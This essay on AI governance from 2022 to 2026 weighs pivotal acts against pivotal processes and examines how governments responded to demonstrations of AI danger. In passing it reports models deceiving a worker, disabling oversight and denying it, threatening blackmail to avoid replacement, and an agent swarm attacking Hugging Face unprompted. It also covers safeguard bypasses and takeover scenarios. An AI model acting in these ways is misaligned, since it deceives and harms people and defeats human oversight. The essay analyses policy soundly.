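OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. OpenAI described a test in which GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight to persuade a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it. That month the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

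No laboratory paused, but governments became much more active. The White House obtained the companies' voluntary commitments in July, and President Biden signed his executive order on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit. The order's content suggests that the demonstrations mattered. The administration's main statement on AI a year earlier had been about discrimination, privacy and unsafe automated decisions, whereas the order required companies to report very large training runs. That requirement makes little sense unless officials feared what the next model might do.

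Other causes also contributed. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the United States restricted chip exports nearly eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT was a very popular product, so politicians may have been responding to its fame more than to any danger. Biden's deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that the president had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI.

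Chinese officials published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, a little over four months after ChatGPT's release, but they were mainly concerned with what chatbots might tell the public.

Dario Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. If so, the officials who were alarmed then had no good way to use the time a pause would have given them.

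### Warnings that changed little

The evidence became more specific over the next two years. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported that several leading models schemed against their developers in tests, for instance by disabling oversight and then denying it. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4, in a fictional scenario, often threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. That November Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations.

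Federal policy moved in the opposite direction, beginning when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The tests can't have caused this, because the Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024. They weren't persuasive enough to change the new government's plans. They may have had more influence elsewhere, since California, New York and the European Union all adopted new rules for frontier models in 2025.

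Amodei's explanation in *Policy on the AI Exponential* is that the danger was still hard to see. He writes that AI resembled the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency to people who looked only at what it could do at the time. The behaviour in the tests was alarming, but the engineer was fictional and nobody got hurt. Political attention also rose and fell separately from the risk. In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei complained that discussion had shifted from doom to opportunity, although "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

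### DeepSeek as a reason to race

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration. R1 matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several benchmarks, and DeepSeek said the final training run for R1's underlying model cost less than $6 million. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry to concentrate on "competing to win".

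Officials could have seen R1 as a safety problem, because anyone could download it and researchers at Cisco reported that it complied with all 50 of the harmful requests they tried. Several governments banned DeepSeek's app from official devices, but mostly because they feared for their data. The US government's main practical response was a short-lived restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip in April. R1 also revealed a close rival, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, such news makes the leader less careful.

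Still, Trump had already chosen to race when DeepSeek gave him a better argument for it. He announced a $500 billion data-centre project on 21 January and signed an order to remove barriers to American AI on 23 January, before the stock market had reacted to R1.

### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and delayed its general release. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had uncovered security flaws that experts had missed for decades, according to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale.

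This was the closest anyone has come to the scenario Critch described. A company revealed a surprising capability to officials who had shown little interest in regulation, and those officials began working on rules with its help. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes about ten weeks of close work with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, national security agencies and White House offices as they developed their approach. Amodei wrote in June that Mythos had made AI's risks "undeniable" and that many policymakers were now more willing to act. He has an interest in saying so, but the administration's conduct supports his claim.

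Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June, about two months after the announcement. It required agencies to create classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, whom developers and officials would choose together. The scheme was voluntary, and the order ruled out using it to create a licensing requirement.

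The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers might decline to take part, or that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It also describes a shift from AI safety towards security. The order covers models based only on their hacking ability, so it could miss a model that deceived its developers but was mediocre at hacking. Three days later, Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. Mythos had frightened the administration much more about who might use such a model than about whether people could control it.

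### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its next model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for trusted partners who defend computer systems. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut off both models for everybody.

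Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and officials had learned of it. The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, as saying that the technique could help make a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

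Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. When it repeated the exercise, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. If that is right, the withdrawal did almost nothing to limit attackers.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. According to Anthropic, government testers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That assessment fits Anthropic's version of events better than Sacks's, but the report of it comes from Anthropic.

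The government's hostility towards Anthropic may explain why it treated the company so harshly, but it doesn't explain the whole policy. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But two weeks later they asked OpenAI, which had no such feud with them, to limit a release of its own.

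*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get comparable capabilities elsewhere. The restriction's legal basis was also doubtful. Rozenshtein thinks officials probably used a type of letter that immediately imposes an export licence requirement, as they had earlier to stop chip sales to China. But export law has not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software remotely, and an essay in the Harvard Law Review also doubts that it applies.

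A demonstration can guide policy only if people agree on how serious the danger is, and they had no common scale for judging it. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each method of bypassing a model's safeguards on four criteria: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion if other models could do the same work. Yet it led to a much stronger response than the original Mythos announcement, which had revealed far more.

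### From a voluntary scheme to approval

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, quotes OpenAI as saying that this process should not become "the long-term default", and worries that such limits will help Chinese competitors. The administration cleared a general release on 8 July.

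*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the scheme voluntary in name only, because after June every developer knew what might happen if it refused a request. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's limited release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick himself used the language of licensing, saying the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

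Officials kept the framework for these reviews secret. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that the public still didn't know which models the framework covers or who has access to it. It was also unclear whether participating companies may share their models with foreign governments.

By the six tests, this arrangement has more force and speed than any American law on frontier models. It isn't very durable because it depends on executive discretion, and outsiders can't verify how officials use that discretion. The James Madison Institute fears that a president who can cut off a company's revenue could demand political concessions. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime because it is arbitrary and applies after release.

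The mechanism Critch described may also make companies less open. Anthropic had been unusually open about what Mythos could do, and then lost its best products for 19 days because of a partner's research. Other companies may respond by showing officials less or discouraging partners from looking for flaws. A rule with published standards would make this less likely, because developers would know in advance which findings could stop a release.

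### Pressure from inside the industry

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. More than 1,200 had signed by the next day, according to Fortune (2026), including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Supporting the ability to slow down is easier than supporting an actual slowdown.

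Amodei went further on 12 September, writing that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and alarmed by the incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months, and argued that even one or two extra years of alignment research would greatly reduce the risk.

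Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination might be illegal. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. This is a pivotal process in outline, although Amodei wants to slow development rather than stop it.

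Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that other company heads, including Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, quickly supported the call. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, also names Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis as a supporter. Some politicians wanted companies to act without waiting for a law. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the signers asked all frontier laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties could verify.

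Trump was not persuaded and said no regulation was needed, according to Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*. The White House did later publish an accord that, by Amodei's account, encouraged other companies to accept embedded evaluators too. But Washington responded more mildly to an incident in which AI agents had escaped control than to a disputed flaw in Fable 5's safeguards.

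*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Axios reported that Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. Critics of Trump have a similar worry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown could protect its lead. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also points to the timing, because Anthropic had reportedly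 filed for its share offering days before publishing an earlier warning in June.

A proposer's motive matters less if the rule would work no matter who proposed it. A mandatory wait before a stronger model helps build its successor would hurt the leading company most, because it gets such models first. Expensive audits would be easier for Anthropic to afford than for a small competitor, so the charge of regulatory capture is stronger against the audits than against the wait. But a warning of danger from someone with trillions of dollars at stake is bound to persuade officials less than one from the "neutral" outsiders Critch had in mind.

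### What the public and experts want

Americans supported slowing AI well before the industry did. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 69 percent favoured a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In 2025 Gallup found that 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. An October 2026 AP-NORC poll found that most adults think AI is developing too fast.

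Poll respondents give up nothing by favouring caution, and these questions differ too much to show a trend. But support was high both in 2023, when the federal government was writing rules, and in 2025, when it was removing them, so public opinion alone can't explain the change in policy. Public opinion may matter more now that AI has become an election issue.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, letting them see each other's reasons and revise their answers. For most of the 24 risks, the experts gave developers of general-purpose models and governance bodies a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. Ordinary users and other affected people usually got 2 or 3, although the experts judged them the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues conclude that those best placed to act have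 weak incentives to do so, which is the usual problem with a public good.

The experts estimated a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as before, and a 12 percent chance if they took practical, cost-effective measures. For competition between developers, the estimate fell from 16.6 to 7 percent. On these estimates, such partial measures would remove about half the risk, but the remaining risk would still be large.

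In these figures, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and the latter is far less severe than extinction. Each expert also had to imagine what "cost-effective measures" would involve. The survey took place before Mythos, so its results don't reflect any effect that demonstration had on expert opinion.

### Which evidence moved which government

The American government acted fastest when it saw a threat from a foreign enemy. DeepSeek was a foreign rival, and Mythos was a tool that foreign hackers might use against banks and power grids. Evidence that a model might deceive or escape its makers has had less effect in Washington, at least under Trump. Biden's administration responded more to safety warnings, but it never had to react to a model like Mythos, so nobody can tell how much of the difference was due to the evidence and how much to the president. Chinese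 officials responded to ChatGPT by controlling what chatbots say, and the British government responded to the 2023 warnings with a summit and a testing institute.

Officials also tended to use powers they already had. Biden relied on a 1950 defence production law, and the Commerce Department adapted a letter it had used for chips. This supports the 2022 commenter's argument that a shock mostly helps people who have prepared. In June 2026 Anthropic had a proposal for mandatory testing ready, but Congress had not passed it, so the government used an export rule written for other purposes.

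No government in the four episodes ordered its own companies to stop training more powerful models. The strongest response delayed public access by a few weeks while development continued. So the record supports Critch's claim that demonstrations can bring outsiders into regulation, but only for limited measures, most of them aimed at misuse.

Even that conclusion is weakly supported. If a government had an even chance of tightening its AI policy in any given period, whether or not anyone demonstrated a danger, tighter policy would still follow at least two of four demonstrations 69 percent of the time, and all four 6 percent of the time. The four episodes are also famous partly because governments reacted to them or conspicuously failed to. A list of episodes chosen for their political effects would probably omit the one from March 2022, when researchers reported that a drug-discovery model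 had proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, including the nerve agent VX, in under six hours.

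## How advocates and critics read the record

Critch claimed in 2022 that many institutions acting together would be safer and more practical than one developer acting alone. Slow treaties and weak laws don't refute this comparison if unilateral action looks even worse, so the unilateral route needs the same scrutiny.

### What became of the single act

There is no public evidence that any developer has adopted a plan to disable its rivals since 2022, or tried to. This is only weak evidence that none has, because a company with such a plan would hide it. One commenter under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* objected to treating unilateral strategies as villainous and unmentionable, because people would then hide their real views. The lack of a pivotal act so far also doesn't show that one can't happen. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* includes the argument that AGI is new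 to history, and that its effects need not be small just because other events had small ones.

The necessary hacking ability may be getting closer. A developer that could direct a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face would have some of the power Critch warned about. Anthropic, by contrast, has so far given its best hacking models to organisations that defend computer systems. That is a small step towards a far more secure internet, the first half of Critch's immune system.

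A lone developer would still need an AI it could trust, enough of a lead to use it, freedom from interference by its own government, and an act that stopped every rival. The record is discouraging on the first three conditions. METR could not confidently rule out misalignment in Anthropic's models, competitors are close behind the leaders, and the US government showed with Fable 5 that it is willing to intervene.

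If the four conditions were independent and each had an even chance of being met, the act would succeed about 6 percent of the time. The same method gives a process that must pass all six tests less than a 2 percent chance. These estimates depend mostly on how many conditions someone chose to list, so they can't show which route is better. The evidence does show that the unilateral route has serious problems of its own, which people can overlook when they compare it with disappointing summits.

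### Racing without a pivotal act

Critch expected a laboratory that planned a pivotal act to frighten its rivals into racing. No leading laboratory announced such a plan, and the race sped up anyway. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, put annual investment in AI at hundreds of billions of dollars and compared the people and money devoted to it with a dozen Manhattan Projects.

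Aguirre attributes the race mainly to other motives. Companies hope to replace human labour and capture part of the world's $100 trillion annual output, of which even 1 percent would be $1 trillion. Governments speak of economic and scientific leadership, but he believes they privately see AGI as a military revolution comparable to nuclear weapons. Many developers also hope to cure diseases, and each participant tends to think it would use AGI's power best.

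This doesn't contradict Critch, who said that pivotal act plans would make racing worse, not that racing would stop without them. But it suggests that disavowing such plans achieves little while the commercial rewards are so large.

There is also some evidence of the fear he described. In 2017 emails later released in Elon Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI's founders worried that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an AGI dictatorship, and they wanted OpenAI to prevent it. Fear of a single winner helped motivate a second competitor, whether or not DeepMind intended any such thing. Governments now have a similar fear of each other.

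### Why MIRI turned to governments

In 2017 the strategy of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, was for a careful team to build a limited, aligned AGI and use it to end the period of acute danger with a single act. By the end of 2020 MIRI's leaders thought their main research programme had largely failed. In June 2022 Yudkowsky still argued that someone had to perform a pivotal act, although he expected nobody to succeed.

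In March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4's release, Eliezer Yudkowsky called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In January 2024 MIRI made an international halt its main goal, ahead of technical research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and the reaction to ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made the public and policymakers seem easier to reach.

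MIRI now argues that a superintelligence would kill everyone unless its makers aligned it, which nobody knows how to do, so a developer can't safely use one to stop other developers. In MIRI's view, states already have the power to stop developers by ordinary means and should therefore agree to a halt.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) recommends first building an "off switch", the ability to monitor frontier development and stop it if necessary. Governments could build this without agreeing that a halt is needed, and it would also help against terrorism and geopolitical instability. If an AI disaster later persuaded them that catastrophe was imminent, they could use the switch to pause development briefly. An outline of the same analysis, also titled *Summary*, names three other paths: light regulation, an American national project, and threats of sabotage between states. It reports that MIRI expects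 only the off switch and halt to avoid catastrophe.

Yudkowsky has accepted much of Critch's preferred method. Under MIRI's plan, several states would each install part of the system, and could do so step by step. But MIRI has not adopted Critch's main reason for rejecting a single pivotal act. Critch thinks that planning such an act makes a laboratory more dangerous, while MIRI gave up on it because it thinks no laboratory could perform it safely. Solving alignment would weaken MIRI's reason but not Critch's.

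They may also still disagree about force. In 2022 a commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* suggested that every practical route to a pivotal outcome might include steps too extreme for respectable politics. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which allows military attacks on forbidden projects, fits that suggestion. Yudkowsky has changed his mind more about who should act than about how much coercion is needed.

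Sceptics answer that a halt needs the political will that governments have lacked. MIRI agrees that the will is missing, but argues that more people can support an off switch than a halt, because they need only want the option of stopping. A halt would also need a way to end. Yudkowsky suggests using the time to make people more intelligent through biotechnology so that they can solve alignment, but nobody knows how long that would take.

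### Partial measures and the next crisis

Incrementalists accept that today's rules are too weak, but think their effects accumulate, because each rule removes some risk or trains people who can enforce something stronger. They expect that a crisis will eventually make governments willing to act, and that governments will then use whatever tools are ready. They therefore think reporting laws and testing institutes are worth building even if they can't stop anybody now. The use of an export rule against Fable 5 supports their view that governments will use existing tools.

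However, some measures don't last. President Trump revoked Biden's order in a day, and companies abandoned promises to pause that had looked like a basis for law. Governments may also respond to a crisis by racing, as the US government did after DeepSeek released R1. If the first serious loss of control kills everyone, the crisis that incrementalists are waiting for will come too late. Their best reply is that these are reasons to write measures into law early and have them ready for the right emergency. Their only reply to the possibility that the first disaster kills everyone is that a smaller one may come before it.

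Some campaigners think gradualism is too timid. Alfour (2026) reports in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year. Some people had advised the group to discuss current issues instead of extinction, but 112 of the lawmakers backed its campaign on extinction risk, superintelligence and binding regulation. If all 112 sit at Westminster, they make up about 8 percent of the two houses. Supporting a campaign is much easier for a politician than voting for a law that major companies oppose. Still, the result suggests that advocates can talk openly about extinction and still win lawmakers' support, which weakens the case for asking only for small measures.

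### Winning first and negotiating later

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argued that democracies should lead in building powerful AI. A coalition of democracies would build it quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries and gain military superiority, then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. The argument assumes that somebody will build such AI soon, that democracies would use it better than autocracies, and that a country with a commanding lead can negotiate a better settlement. This is probably the closest to a pivotal act of any plan that the head of a leading laboratory has publicly defended, although governments would carry it out together.

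Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, replied that month in a LessWrong essay that the plan also assumes the winner can control what it builds. If it can't, a lead only determines which country loses control of its AI first. Each government therefore has a selfish reason to forbid uncontrollable AI at home, whatever its rival does. The United States and China could each set safety standards for their own companies, then press other countries to do the same.

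This makes restraint much easier to start, since neither country has to trust the other before protecting itself. But a government has to believe in the danger first, and Trump has dismissed it. Supporters of a lead can also answer that control may be possible with enough care, and that being ahead gives a developer time to be careful. However, no American rule requires companies to use a lead that way. Amodei's own September 2026 plan still has the democracies go first, but they begin by slowing down.

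Rivals might not wait for the winner's offer either. Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter by Aguirre, gives four ways a race can end:

- An agreement or an outside force stops it.
- One side builds AGI and stops the others.
- The rivals destroy each other's ability to race.
- Several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time.

Like Katzke and Futerman, Aguirre expects that a state would attack a rival's project before the rival could win, perhaps starting with its training runs or chip factories. He concludes that no existing institution could house such a project without inviting attack.

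### Whether sabotage already deters a winner

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), which he wrote with the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a name modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They reason that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate the others, that its rivals would know this, and that data centres are easy to damage with cyberattacks or missiles. Any state that sought dominance should therefore expect its rivals to cripple the project. They argue that this deterrent already exists.

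If they are right, many states already restrain one another without a treaty. But deterrence depends on detecting a bid for dominance in time, and satellites can spot a data centre but not a better algorithm running inside it. Suppose intelligence agencies raise the alarm over 90 percent of real bids and 10 percent of ordinary projects, and only one large project in 20 is a real bid. Then about two-thirds of the alarms would be false. A state that attacked after every alarm would mostly hit ordinary projects, and a nuclear power might retaliate.

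Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose reducing this danger by making clear what would provoke an attack, building data centres far from cities, and allowing some inspection. These steps would help, but they require the kind of agreement that deterrence was supposed to make unnecessary.

No state has openly attacked a rival's AI project to stop it from building a superintelligence. This could be because deterrence works, or because no government yet thinks a rival is close to building one. Ordinary frontier development has continued, so the threat of attack hasn't deterred it. The threat also offers no protection from a project that everybody wrongly believes to be harmless.

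### Closing off AGI by law

Aguirre wants governments to prevent AGI while encouraging other kinds of AI. He defines AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality, and intelligence at or above the level of the best people. A system with only one or two of these properties can be very useful and still be a tool. He argues that people can't control a system that exceeds them in all three, so whoever wins the race to build one won't keep the power. The concentrated chip industry gives governments a practical way to prevent such a system.

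His plan has four parts:

- Developers would measure and report the computing used to train and run AI, in a form that others can verify.
- Laws and security features built into chips would cap both amounts.
- Developers of the most autonomous, general and capable systems would face strict liability, meaning that they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Safer designs would be exempt.
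- The most dangerous systems would need strong guarantees of safety and control before anyone developed them, with lighter rules for the rest.

Liability would change a company's calculations without requiring a treaty. A 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage would add $1 billion to a project's expected cost, and the company's insurers would want to know why the chance was so high. But no court could collect damages after extinction, and a company can't pay more than it owns, so Aguirre relies on the caps and advance guarantees for those cases.

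The caps run into the weakest-link problem again, because a cap in one country doesn't bind a developer in another. Aguirre argues that controls on the chip supply chain would help, and that countries could begin with oversight and liability while they work towards international agreements. He admits that the political will is missing, and expects that, if it comes in time, it will come from people recognising what AI is doing. For that political will, his plan depends on a demonstration of danger as much as Critch's did.

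### What Critch has said since

Critch signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (Critch, 2023), he supported pausing superintelligence through agreements among individuals, companies and states. He again opposed pivotal acts, because he thought powerful people and institutions usually increase the risk when they pursue grand strategies of their own instead of working as part of society.

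Critch was already very pessimistic, giving humanity about a 20 percent chance of surviving the next 50 years, and less than 10 percent without a major international effort to regulate AI. These figures imply that he put the chance of such an effort above 11 percent, and higher still if the effort might fail. When a reader asked for a story in which humanity succeeds, he replied that he had none. His best guess was a comprehensive global system for regulating computing. He still preferred democratic processes because he thought the alternatives were more likely to end in extinction.

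In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (October 2024), Critch put the chance of extinction by 2050 at 85 percent and attributed 35 of those percentage points to losing control of one of the first AGIs. To reduce that risk, he wanted regulation that allows many uses of AI but rigidly prohibits fully automated AI research.

The other 50 points came from a slower process. Companies would automate one industry after another until the economy no longer needed people, who would then die from pollution, exhausted resources or war. The AI systems might obey their owners perfectly. Critch expected between 1 and 10 percent of people to accept this outcome and gain power as it unfolded.

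On these figures, completely removing the first danger would only lower the total from 85 to about 77 percent, if people who survived it faced the same odds afterwards. This strengthens his case against a single act, because destroying rogue AI would do nothing about companies that use obedient AI legally. It also makes the task of a pivotal process much larger, because countries would have to protect industries that serve people, such as healthcare and farming, for as long as machines could replace them.

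Critch's most recent post on the subject, *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* (Critch, 2026), extends his 2022 argument from laboratories to activists. He criticised Yudkowsky for telling Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the heads of AI companies would discard him if they could, arguing that groups are more likely to try to destroy each other if they believe they must. One commenter answered that people who insist on building something likely to kill everyone really are enemies. Another warned that plans for cooperation will fail if nobody admits how much some company leaders dislike each other. The second objection is a difficulty for Critch's proposal, because a pivotal process needs those leaders to work together.

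### Disputes that the record can't settle

| View | Belief it depends on most | What the record can test |
|---|---|---|
| International halt | No developer will learn to align a superintelligence in time | Whether states will limit their own companies |
| Partial measures | A crisis will leave time to respond | Whether rules last and become stronger |
| Democratic lead | The winner can control its AI | Whether leaders use their lead for safety |
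| Legal limits on AGI | Laws can separate AGI from useful tools | Whether governments adopt and enforce caps |
| Sabotage deterrence | Rivals can recognise a bid for dominance | Whether the threat slows anybody down |

Some disagreements are about the record itself. After Fable 5's withdrawal, an optimist can point out that a government stopped a leading company's model within days, and a pessimist that the company continued its research. Both are correct, but they disagree about which fact better predicts what governments will do next. Governments' response to a serious escape would be much better evidence.

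Other disagreements would remain even if everyone read the governance record the same way. David Dalrymple, who used to run a British government programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees, is more pessimistic than MIRI about international restraint. According to *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he thinks deals to slow frontier AI are no longer viable, partly because of China's drive to make its own advanced chips, but that agreements against misuse are still possible. Yet his estimate of the chance of doom has fallen from above 70 percent in 2022 to under 5 percent.

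The difference comes from his view of alignment. In the podcast *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (Vals and davidad), he argues that recent models have learned enough about human values that further improvement will make them better, not worse. He expects many good AI systems to form a coalition against rogue ones. If so, a failed treaty matters much less. His evidence is mostly his own long conversations with models, and he admits he can't pass it on to others. The podcast's introduction, which Anthropic's Fable 5 wrote, notes that the same conversations would fit a model that had merely learned to imitate what wise-sounding people approve of.

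Different AI timelines lead to similar disagreements. Patel and Erdil could agree about how long treaties take and still disagree about whether one would be in place in time.

People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. In January 2026 Dalrymple estimated the danger at 5 to 8 percent and still called it unacceptable. An essay published by Imagining the Digital Future, *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), argues that measures short of an international ban on more powerful AI may reduce the risk, but not to an acceptable level. If laws and inspections halved the danger, someone who had estimated it at 85 percent would still see a 42.5 percent risk and would say that the process had failed. Someone who had estimated it at 5 percent might call the result a success, even though the first person's estimate would have fallen 17 times as much.
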